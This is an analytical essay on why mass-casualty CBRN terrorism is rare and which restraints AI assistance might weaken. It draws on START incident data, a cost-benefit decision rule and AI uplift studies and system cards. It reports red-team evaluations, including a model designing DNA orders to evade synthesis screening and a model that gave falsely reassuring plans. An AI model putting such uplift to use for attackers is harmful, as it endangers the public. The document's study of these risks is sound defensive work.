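# Which terrorist restraints AI assistance would and would not erode

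## The rarity of mass-casualty terrorism and the explanations for it

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons harm people through toxic chemicals, germs or biological toxins, radioactive material, and nuclear explosions, respectively. States have built all four kinds. Terrorists have shown interest in all four, but they have rarely tried to kill large numbers of people with them and have almost never come close to doing so. Terrorists still do most of their killing with guns, bombs, knives and vehicles.

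Researchers have offered many explanations for the rarity of mass-casualty terrorism. Some argue that terrorists could not carry out such attacks, or doubted that they could. Others argue that terrorists did not want the consequences of success. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems can explain laboratory procedures and help people work out why an experiment failed. In 2025 several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make progress towards a biological or chemical weapon. This kind of help removes the obstacle if terrorists hold back only because the work is too hard for them, but not if they hold back because a massacre would ruin their cause.

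A restraint is anything that leads a violent group or person not to attempt a mass-casualty attack, whether they never consider the idea or drop it after some months of work.

The definition of "mass-casualty" is partly a matter of convention. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, reserve the term "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons that would cause catastrophic casualties, widespread social disruption or devastating economic damage, beyond the effects of all but the largest conventional attacks. A mass-casualty attack is one that meets the casualty criterion. Only nuclear weapons are certain to qualify as WMD. Whether chemical, biological and radiological weapons qualify depends on the agent, how much of it the attacker has and how well the attack works. Most terrorist CBRN attacks have fallen far short.

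Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that AI provides beyond the tools they already had. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, use the internet as the baseline, so a model that only repeats what a patient search would find gives no uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reserve the term "real uplift" for gains in practical laboratory skill, which are distinct from gains in knowledge. They consider the general concept poorly defined unless the attacker, motive and resources are specified.

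### Why a harmful agent is not yet a weapon

Ackerman and Jacome distinguish the harm agent (the chemical, microbe or radioactive substance) from the weapon, which combines the agent with a means of delivery. They argue that the scale of the harm depends almost entirely on how efficiently the agent reaches its targets. States usually work on the agent and its delivery together, but a terrorist group may well make the agent first and then discover that delivery brings its own technical problems and costs. If the agent is alive, the group has to keep it alive and virulent through storage and transport, judge the dose, and release it in conditions that nobody can fully control. The anthrax letters of 2001 contained a sophisticated agent but relied on a crude means of delivery, the post, and killed five people.

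Finding a toxin in someone's flat is therefore weak evidence that the person could have killed many people with it. Claims about AI need the same care, because a model that helps someone obtain an agent has helped with only one part of carrying out a mass-casualty attack.

### The record in numbers

Researchers at the University of Maryland, home of the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), built the largest public database of such cases, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN by Non-State Actors (POICN). In their 2018 account, Ackerman and Jacome counted 517 cases since 1990 in which a non-state actor pursued or tried to use CBRN weapons, and they report that many of these were probably meant to cause mass destruction. Non-state actors have therefore shown real interest in these weapons, though with poor results.

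START now maintains an online successor to POICN, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database. It keeps POICN's variables, and staff add new cases and update old ones, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*. In *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, Binder (2025) counts 593 events in the database, across 65 countries, from 1990 to 2024. The mix of agents has hardly changed from POICN.

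| Agent | Cases in the 2018 account | Share of those 517 cases | Share of the 593 events to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 400 | 77% | 77% |
| Biological | 107 | 21% | 22% |
| Radiological | 55 | 11% | 10% |
| Nuclear | 18 | 3% | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some plotters explored more than one kind of agent.

Ackerman and Jacome attribute 31 percent of the cases to religious extremists, 22 percent to ethno-nationalists, and 11 percent to lone actors or small independent cells with idiosyncratic motives. The rest involve far-right and left-wing groups, cults, single-issue campaigners and unidentified perpetrators. The 11 percent figure understates the role of people acting alone, because lone attackers with a religious or nationalist cause are counted in the larger categories. Binder instead sorts the newer data by type of organisation, attributing 64 percent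 of events to formal groups, 14 percent to individuals and 8 percent to small cells, with the rest unknown.

Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The agent itself is known to have killed someone in only 65 of these, or 23 percent. Binder counts 546 known deaths and at least 5,845 injuries over 35 years. He expects the true figures to be higher, because public information on 28 of the attacks is too limited to count the dead. Even so, the known toll is about two deaths per attack. By comparison, the hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in one morning without any CBRN weapon.

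The attacks also came in three main waves, leaving aside 22 that the Chinese government reported for 1998. Binder traces each wave to one organisation: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency, and Binder thinks researchers have done harm by grouping insurgents' use of chemicals with terrorism. The number of events has gradually fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. The decline is sharpest for the kinds of attack that could be most catastrophic. Since 2011 the database has recorded no attack or attempted attack with a biological agent other than a toxin, and toxins do not spread from person to person.

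Ackerman and Jacome find no unequivocal case of a non-state actor carrying out a true mass-destruction attack. Their nearest candidates are Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, which killed several thousand people and may have been sabotage, and a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia with hundreds of casualties. In each case, either the intention or the number of victims is in doubt. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warn authorities against exaggerating the threat, though they expect the potential for a genuine WMD event to persist and perhaps grow.

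### What the databases miss

START's researchers work only from public sources, without restricted government material or interviews with investigators, so the quality of press and court reporting is important. Ackerman and Pinson (2022) observe in *Speaking Truth to Sources* that datasets of this type rarely include an explanation of how credible their sources are. POICN was meant to do better, and in *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2019) present its way of validating incidents as one of its distinguishing features.

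Validation cannot add cases that nobody reported, so the data depend heavily on what governments choose to publish. Chinese authorities reported 24 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 22 took place in 1998 and were all by a single group. The United States, by contrast, is overrepresented. It accounts for 35 percent of the people in a companion database of individual attackers, and Binder thinks relatively open courts explain this better than any real surplus of American plotters.

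The main database also understates what a determined poisoner can do, because it is for ideologically motivated events, with a few doubtful cases included, and START records purely criminal ones separately. START's first collection of criminal cases has 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. In the companion database, which covers both ideological and criminal attackers, twelve individuals carried out plots that killed five or more people, 203 in all, and Binder reports that all twelve had a criminal motive.

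For studying restraint, though, the worst gap in the databases is the plots that never became visible. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and suggests, but cannot show, that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons and given up. If a group rejects the idea in one conversation, there is no event to record. The databases are therefore much weaker evidence of why attempts are rare than of the fact that they are.

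START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as December 31, 2024, so nearly all the events it records happened before AI systems could offer a would-be attacker much help.

### Practical and strategic constraints

In *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism* (2012), the terrorism scholar James Forest divides the explanations for the rarity of mass-casualty terrorism into practical constraints, which limit what a group can do, and strategic constraints, which bear on whether such an attack would serve the group's purposes.

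He further divides the practical constraints into technical and environmental ones. The technical constraints come from the complexity of the weapons, since each complication lowers the chance of success and usually raises the price. The environmental constraints come from the group's surroundings. Few sources of CBRN weapons exist, their owners do not want to share them, and governments watch the trade in materials and the borders across which a group might have to carry them. Local conditions also matter a lot, since a group that can pass as a legitimate business, in a country that leaves it alone, can work far more freely than a cell in hiding.

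Seven explanations come out of Forest's discussion:

- CBRN weapons are technically difficult to make, handle and deliver.
- Planners fear failure, especially as they can seldom test such a weapon before staking an operation on it.
- The work calls for scientists and engineers, whom most groups have struggled to attract.
- Guns and explosives are familiar and usually serve a group's aims at less cost and risk.
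- A massacre might repel the group's constituency, the people it claims to fight for and depends on for recruits, money and shelter.
- Governments would probably retaliate with enough force to threaten the group's survival.
- Ideology may rule such weapons out, as with Marxist insurgents who hope one day to govern the country they would be poisoning.

Forest then places groups on a grid, with practical constraints on one axis and strategic constraints on the other. He rated both as high for most of the groups that worried American counterterrorism officials in 2012. A few groups, such as Hezbollah, which had money and equipment, faced low practical constraints, and a few others, such as apocalyptic cults, faced low strategic ones. He thought al-Qaeda had little strategic reason to abstain and that practical obstacles held it back. He found no group at the time that faced low constraints of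 both kinds.

The grid is mainly useful for framing the question. Forest placed the groups by judgement from public information, and a group's position may change over time. It also depends on the weapon. A crude device using common industrial chemicals takes far less skill than a nuclear bomb. A small radiological attack might suit the strategy of a group with political aims that would never release a contagious disease, because nobody could guarantee that the disease would spare the group's own people.

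### Restraint and prevention

Police and intelligence services are deliberately not among the seven explanations, because they mostly stop people whom the restraints have already failed to stop. Someone arrested while preparing a chemical attack, for example, wanted to carry it out and thought it worth trying.

Prevention accounts for a good part of the record. In an October 2024 talk, summarised in START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, Binder compared 308 failed or abandoned plots with 283 attacks. Planners are known to have abandoned only about 32 of the 308, so restraint in the strict sense explains a small share of the visible failures. Binder noted that many plots were discovered through chance encounters with the police and few through informants or sting operations, though he suspected that surveillance played a larger part than public accounts indicate.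 *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, which used POICN, likewise found that successful interdictions often followed surveillance or searches based on probable cause, the American legal standard for suspecting a crime.

Restraint and intervention by the authorities can both act on the same plot. Binder describes a cell in Sydney that the Islamic State directed from Syria in 2017. Its members planned a chemical attack, switched to bombing an aircraft, failed, and returned to the chemical plan, at which point the authorities stopped them. Some restraint was at work when they first changed course, but by the end only the authorities were preventing an attack.

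The boundary between restraint and prevention blurs when people expect to be caught. A group that drops a plan because it expects the police to notice its purchases has restrained itself, even though the police caused the fear, whereas a supplier reporting the group counts as prevention. The distinction matters for forecasts about AI because weaker restraints would mean more attempts, and the security services would have to stop more plots to keep the number of attacks from rising.

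Forest's two categories do not show which of the seven restraints AI assistance would weaken, so each has to be considered separately. For instance, he classes the preference for conventional weapons as strategic, but groups have that preference partly because the alternatives are costly and unreliable, and AI assistance might change both. A chatbot seems less likely to make a group's supporters more tolerant of mass murder.

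## How to tell which restraints depend on ability

Suppose someone gave a violent group a weapon that could kill thousands of people and the means to deliver it. If the group would then use it, only a lack of ability had been holding it back, so the restraint was ability-based. If the group would still refuse because of what it wants, the restraint is motive-based.

The group has to believe that the weapon works, or it will be as afraid of failure as before.

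In *Would Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Frost (2005) judged which groups would use a nuclear weapon if they had one, setting aside their chances of getting it. Frost considered apocalyptic cults the most dangerous, because neither law nor ordinary morality would constrain them and threats would not deter them. Al-Qaeda came next, because it claimed a divine mandate, had no fixed homeland and had a small, scattered constituency. Frost thought nationalist and separatist groups were the least likely to use one, because an enemy can strike their homeland and their constituencies can restrain them. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon, so the ranking is based on reasoning about the groups' aims and circumstances.

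A group might also keep such a weapon without using it. Dunn (2005), in *Can al Qaeda Be Deterred from Using Nuclear Weapons?*, examined the widespread assumption that al-Qaeda would quickly use any CBRN weapon it acquired, and thought that a nuclear weapon might prove too valuable to detonate. Global Security Review summarises an argument by Christopher McIntosh and Ian Storey that a group with a nuclear weapon has several options short of immediate use, from open blackmail to keeping the weapon's existence secret. Ellingsen (2009), however, used game theory in *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice* to argue that blackmail and deterrence are almost never the terrorist's best use of the weapon. Here, a group that only makes threats counts as restrained, though its threats could do a lot of harm.

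### The test applied to the seven explanations

| Explanation | With a working weapon in hand |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Vanishes |
| Fear of failure | Mostly vanishes, though the police might still intervene before the attack |
| Need for experts | Vanishes |
| Preference for guns and explosives | Mixed: the extra cost and unreliability vanish, but poor control may remain |
| Loss of the constituency's support | Remains |
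| Fear of retaliation | Remains for most groups, though a few welcome retaliation |
| Ideology | Remains at first, but may bend |

The preference for conventional weapons is the most mixed case, because it depends partly on ability and partly on other things. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on interviews with experienced laboratory professionals, lists defects of biological weapons unrelated to how hard they are to make. Nobody can aim a virus or control when it spreads, and a group that vaccinated its own people beforehand would probably give itself away. Even a free and perfectly reliable virus would have these defects. A chemical weapon would have fewer of them because it does not spread from person to person.

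The US National Academies note that some non-state actors fear retaliation, while others, including the Islamic State and American groups that hope to hasten society's collapse, seek it in order to start a wider war or fulfil apocalyptic beliefs.

Ideology is hard to judge because a group with no realistic chance of getting such a weapon has had little reason to decide whether its beliefs allow one. Forest lists events that might change a group's mind, such as a government's chemical attack on its own people, a fear of becoming irrelevant, or a rival's decision to use such a weapon first. AI assistance could indirectly weaken ideological restraint through the last of these, since one group's success might tempt others.

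### A simple decision rule

AI assistance will rarely amount to a free weapon that is certain to work, so it helps to have a rule for the cases in between. A group attempts the attack if

p(V − B) − (1 − p)F − c > A

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success to the group, B the backlash that success would bring, F the cost of failure, c the effort of preparing the attack, and A the value of the best conventional attack the group could carry out instead. All the terms except p are in the same arbitrary units.

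The values are the group's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Ellingsen treats the quantities in his model of nuclear terrorism the same way. An AI system that made a group overconfident could therefore lead to more attempts without more successes.

If a group were given a working weapon for free, p would be 1 and c would be 0, so the left-hand side would reduce to V − B. If V − B is greater than A and the group still abstains today, its restraint is ability-based. If V − B is no greater than A, its restraint is motive-based, and no amount of technical help would remove it.

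AI assistance directly affects p and c by helping people avoid mistakes and saving them time and money. It does not directly change how much a group wants mass death (V), how its supporters and enemies would react (B), or what it would lose if a plot failed (F). But it may well raise A. Olvera argues that help with planning and operations also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier, so AI has not yet much changed the choice between these and biological weapons. Substitution means choosing one weapon over another because it has become relatively cheaper, surer or more useful, and AI could cause substitution toward biological weapons or away from them.

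Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Let V be 100 and F be 10 for every group, and suppose that AI assistance raises p from 0.05 to 0.8, a deliberately large jump, and cuts c from 10 to 3.

| Group | B | A | Value of an attempt without AI | Value of an attempt with AI | Decision with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement that depends on its constituency | 120 | 0 or more | −20.5 | −21 | No attempt |
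| Cult | 0 | 5 | −14.5 | 75 | Attempt |
| Middling group | 60 | 20 | −17.5 | 27 | Attempt |
| The same middling group, if AI also improves its conventional attacks | 60 | 30 | −17.5 | 27 | No attempt |

For the cult with AI, for example, the sum is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 − 3, or 75. Without AI, none of the groups makes an attempt, and even a group that welcomed retaliation (B = −20) would hold back, because an attempt would be worth −13.5 to it.

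The movement's result is odd at first sight, since AI makes the attack easier and yet slightly less attractive. Success would leave the movement 20 points worse off, whereas failure would cost it only 10, so it would rather fail. Gathering the terms in p gives the general point. The left-hand side of the rule equals

p(V − B + F) − F − c

so when B exceeds V + F, every increase in p makes the attack less attractive. For the movement, the higher chance of success takes away 7.5 points and the saving in effort gives back 7. If B lies between V and V + F, greater ability does make the attack less unattractive, but even certain success would not be worth having.

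The rule also shows how much help each group would need. When c is 3, the cult attempts the attack once p passes about 0.16. The middling group waits until p passes 0.66, or 0.86 if AI has raised A to 30. Modest assistance would therefore matter mainly for groups that fear no backlash, and the middling group would attempt the attack only if the assistance became very reliable.

Ellingsen's model closely resembles this rule. In each round of a game, a terrorist can carry out a cheap conventional attack with an 80 percent chance of success, or start an expensive nuclear project that takes three rounds and has a chance of 10 percent or less. After a nuclear success, the terrorist has to lie low for several rounds. Ellingsen averaged 10,000 runs at each setting and found that an impatient terrorist does better with conventional attacks, because the nuclear payoff comes too late. The smaller the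 chance of nuclear success, the more patient the terrorist must be for the nuclear project to be the better choice.

The simple rule counts this delay only as part of c, which probably gives it too little weight. If AI shortened a project, the project might appeal more to leaders who worry that followers will lose faith in them during a long silence. Ellingsen also found that a nuclear project can have a high expected value and still be very risky, because almost all of that value comes from rare successes. Cautious leaders might reject such a project even when the rule favors it, and a higher p would make it less risky.

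Ellingsen's game does not include backlash from an audience. He assumed a terrorist who wants only destruction, because that is presumably the hardest kind to deter. An earlier model by Raymond Franck and Francois Melese did include an audience, which the terrorists hope to impress without alienating, and they concluded from it that fanatical groups pose a greater threat than political ones. Ellingsen complained that some of their conclusions did little more than restate their assumptions. The same complaint applies to the table above, where the cult attacks largely because its B is assumed to be zero. Values of B for real groups have to come from evidence about those groups.

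### Forest's argument from availability

Forest thought in 2012 that the historical record showed terrorists were restrained by more than a lack of ability. Private firms dealing in CBRN materials and technologies had multiplied around the world over the previous few decades, which should have loosened the practical constraints on terrorists, yet there had been only a handful of CBRN attacks. He inferred that wider availability had "not contributed meaningfully toward a rise" in attacks or plots, and that other constraints must also be influencing terrorists' decisions. If he is right, AI assistance might also lower the practical barriers without producing many more attacks.

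The decline in START's later data fits his premise, but his inference is weaker. By his own account, governments had spent two decades tightening controls on trade and borders, so although more firms had the materials, it is not clear that terrorists could get them more easily.

Materials are also useless without skill. If a group has a 0.5 chance of obtaining the materials and then a 0.05 chance of making and delivering a working weapon, its overall chance of success is 0.025. If everyone could obtain the materials, that chance would rise only to 0.05. The cult in the example would still abstain, because with c at 10 it needs a chance of success of about 0.23 before it would attack. Attacks could therefore have stayed rare even if every group had been eager, as long as skill was the bottleneck. AI assistance affects skill, so the history of access to materials is a poor guide to its effects.

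Crude chemical weapons are better evidence for Forest's argument. The ingredients are common and the skill required is modest, so a lack of materials or expertise cannot explain much of the restraint. But most groups can probably kill more people with guns and explosives, so the rarity of crude chemical weapons may show only that terrorists have better options. It is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a weapon that could kill thousands.

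Later in the article, Forest asks whether more groups would pursue CBRN weapons if they became easier to make, or whether strategic constraints would still hold them back. He leaves the question for further research.

### Unwilling or unable

A group that never attempted an attack because it lacked the ability looks the same in the record as a group that never wanted to attack. In the worked example, the movement, the cult and the middling group behave differently only when their ability changes. Without AI, all three abstain, so a database of attacks from that period would have no entry for any of them.

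Without direct evidence, experts rely on judgement, and their judgements of terrorists' ability and will tend to correlate. Ellingsen charted a selection of authors by whether they thought terrorists would use nuclear weapons and whether they thought terrorists could build them. Most authors believed both or doubted both. Acton (2008) reproduced the chart in *Would they?* and guessed that terrorism experts who doubt that terrorists want nuclear weapons select evidence that building them is hard, while technical experts who think building them is not so hard tend to assume that terrorists want them.

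Will and ability may also be linked because each affects the other. A group that badly wants a weapon will recruit people and save money for it, which can make the group more capable. People may lose interest in a weapon they think they could never build, and AI assistance could then revive an interest that nobody had reason to record before. Whatever the explanation, an expert's confidence that terrorists are uninterested should count for less if it comes from the same reading of the evidence as the belief that they are incapable.

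Abstention by people and groups that already have the ability is better evidence about motive than abstention by a poor and isolated cell. Forest interprets the apparent lack of interest among capable groups as a sign of strategic restraint.

A similar comparison is possible for scientists. Olvera reports two estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities and more in the private sector. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, estimated 40 to 70, using stricter assumptions about practical knowledge and unsupervised access to laboratories. Nobody in either group has carried out an unequivocal mass-casualty attack.

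How reassuring this is depends on the attempt rate, the share of people who would start work on such an attack in a given year. At a rate of one in a million, 10,000 capable people would produce one attempt in a century, so thirty years without one would be unsurprising. At a rate of one in 10,000, they would have produced about thirty attempts in those thirty years, and we would surely know of some. If Sharkey is roughly right, the wish to carry out such an attack cannot be common among capable scientists, but it could still exist at a rate too low to notice. If Montague is right, the group is so small that we can learn very little from its restraint. Scientists with careers and colleagues may also be less inclined to violence than some of the novices whom AI could make capable.

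### Whether terrorists calculate

The decision rule assumes that terrorists weigh gains against costs. Political scientists have a similar theory, the strategic model, in which people choose terrorism when they expect it to bring greater political gains, after subtracting costs, than other forms of protest. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, found that the model fits the record of terrorist behaviour poorly. He concluded that terrorists are rational but use terrorism mainly to form strong emotional ties with fellow terrorists. The essayist Gwern similarly argues in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* that terrorist groups sabotage their own stated aims and that their members are looking for status and belonging.

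*What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a reply to *What Terrorists Really Want*, argues that Abrahms went too far in rejecting strategic models, and that the behaviour he found puzzling can be explained strategically by looking at the groups' internal dynamics.

If Abrahms is right, it makes more sense to change V than to replace the rule. Members who mainly want comradeship may get as much of it from a bomb plot as from a biological one. They would also gain less from an AI system that replaced their fellow plotters, since they joined for the company.

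If we stretched V to cover anything a terrorist does, the rule would fit every choice and so could not predict which one a terrorist will make. Ellingsen avoids this by requiring only that terrorists rank outcomes consistently and choose accordingly, whatever they want and however mistaken their beliefs. This is stricter than calling anyone who uses means to achieve ends "rational", a definition he rejects as useless. It is looser than the economic standard of self-interest and realistic expectations, which he doubts terrorists meet.

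The mistakes could matter a great deal. Forest cites research by Max Abrahms and Karolina Lula finding that Osama bin Laden overestimated the chance that the September 11 attacks would force concessions from the United States. Al-Qaeda instead lost its haven in Afghanistan and many of its leaders.

Suppose the movement in the example believes the backlash would be 60 when it would really be 120. Without AI, this error raises the apparent value of an attempt by 3 points, from −20.5 to −17.5, and the movement still abstains. With AI, the same error raises it by 48 points, from −21 to 27, and the movement goes ahead unless it has a conventional attack worth at least 27.

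## Technical difficulty

Mass-casualty weapons are hard to make, and AI assistance is more directly relevant to this restraint than to any other. An attack requires success at all five stages: finding information, planning, obtaining materials, producing the agent in a laboratory, and delivering it to the intended victims.

### Information and planning

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, argued in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (February 2026) that someone who gets a synthesised answer to a question is in a very different position from someone who has to search for the pieces and will probably miss some. He was disagreeing with early sceptics, who had argued that a chatbot could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not.

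Novices do much better with AI on biology tasks that involve no hands-on laboratory work. When Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology tasks to do at a computer, access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The 4.16-fold improvement they highlight is a ratio of odds, so it somewhat overstates the gain in accuracy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Virologists average 22 percent on questions within their own specialties, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

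Finding something harmful is only a small part of the problem, though. In 2022 scientists at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic chemicals instead of safe ones, and within hours it generated thousands of candidates. Peter Bergen retells the episode in his history of terrorists' CBRN efforts for CTC Sentinel (2026) and cites the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who pointed out that a list of chemicals does not show that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable and effective.

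*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known early trial of attack planning, in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. RAND reported in 2024 that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). The trial used chatbots from the summer of 2023, so the result is almost no guide to current models.

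Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, then ran their own, far larger study, with 527 non-experts and a pre-release model. Each participant received a target, an agent and a budget. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000 wanted to obtain and move nuclear material. Some participants planned with a search engine, some planned with the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored all the plans without knowing which involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

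| Weapon | Share of AI-assisted plans in which experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivery with AI | Estimated chance of mass casualties with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | Not assessed |

The model often explained things as well as an expert teacher, but its users wrote materially better plans than people with a search engine only for radiological weapons. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. The nuclear scenario ended with smuggled material, so the 8 percent is not the chance of a working bomb. All the percentages for delivery and casualties are expert guesses, because nobody carried out the plans. When the researchers retested the model after Amazon added safeguards, it no longer met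 the threshold for radiological weapons.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, from November 2026, which tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The trial adds little, because the sample was tiny and had one large outlier, and because comparing two models is a poor way to find out how much either adds to a web search.

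Experts who probe a model themselves tend to be more impressed. For Claude Mythos 5.1's September 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that rarely refused. They found it very strong at logistics, choosing scenarios and summarising research. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it zero.

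They also found that some doses and yields were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten. Until someone challenged it, the model tended to reassure users that practical obstacles would not matter. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, and the rest carried them forward. A novice who is confident in a plan may therefore be further from success than the plan suggests.

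Public users should get less help than Anthropic's testers did, since released models have safeguards, but these are uneven. Bergen cites research by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which queried 27 models about such weapons and found that a third gave real assistance with making one or planning an attack.

### Materials and the type of weapon

AI can tell a buyer what to look for, but it cannot supply the goods. How much this matters depends on the weapon.

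Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his job because of his militant views. According to CTC Sentinel, Mahmood showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb, and bin Laden claimed to have the fissile material for one. Al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste instead. The group had a willing expert adviser, which is roughly what AI offers, but the advice was useless without fissile material, which states guard closely.

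Chemical weapons are at the other extreme, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Chlorine, for example, is widely available in the Middle East for treating water. But an attacker needs a lot of the agent, so producing it on a large scale and delivering it efficiently are harder than getting the ingredients.

A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a small amount could in principle do enormous harm. This makes laboratory skill a larger share of the difficulty, so good advice can help more. Materials are still an obstacle, which governments could strengthen. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but Transformer reported that no American law required them to as of February 2026. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would get past such checks and still work, and the model met all the criteria for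 one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that scores on this test show much about whether the designs would function.

So AI should matter least for nuclear weapons and could matter most for biological ones, although Gupta and colleagues measured the smallest gain in planning for biology. Both can be true if most of the difficulty in biology is in the laboratory work, which a written plan does not test.

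### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did test people doing laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

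All participants had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them biology. They received goals instead of instructions and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The main outcome was success at the middle three tasks.

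People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. At the start, these included the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
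| Kept cells alive to the required standard | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterward and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

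The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, but it was too small to be more than weak evidence against a moderate one. It was sized for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Success was so much rarer than that that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On the main outcome alone, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

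The study also left out work that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and linking the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could use AI only during sessions and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could use AI and study for years.

### Whether advice can replace tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for such results is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. One kind is skill of hand and eye, such as working without contaminating a sample or noticing that cells look unhealthy. The other is know-how that experienced scientists could put into words but have never written down, such as what usually goes wrong with a procedure and what to try next. A chatbot cannot give anyone manual skill, but it might supply a lot of the unwritten know-how. Much of the dispute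 is about how much of the difficulty comes from each kind.

OpenAI treats tacit knowledge and troubleshooting as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. The September 2026 system card for its GPT-6 Astra model reports four written tests of these skills. Astra refuses some of the questions, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

| Test | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct | OpenAI's expert threshold |
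|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

On this basis, OpenAI takes the precaution of treating the model as able to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats, but says laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Astra falls short on only one test, which covers well-known published procedures that one might expect to be the easiest. The scores are evidently not a simple measure of how useful a model would be in the laboratory.

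OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation. Yet in the laboratory in 2025, the novices with access to o3 and other models did no better than the control group.

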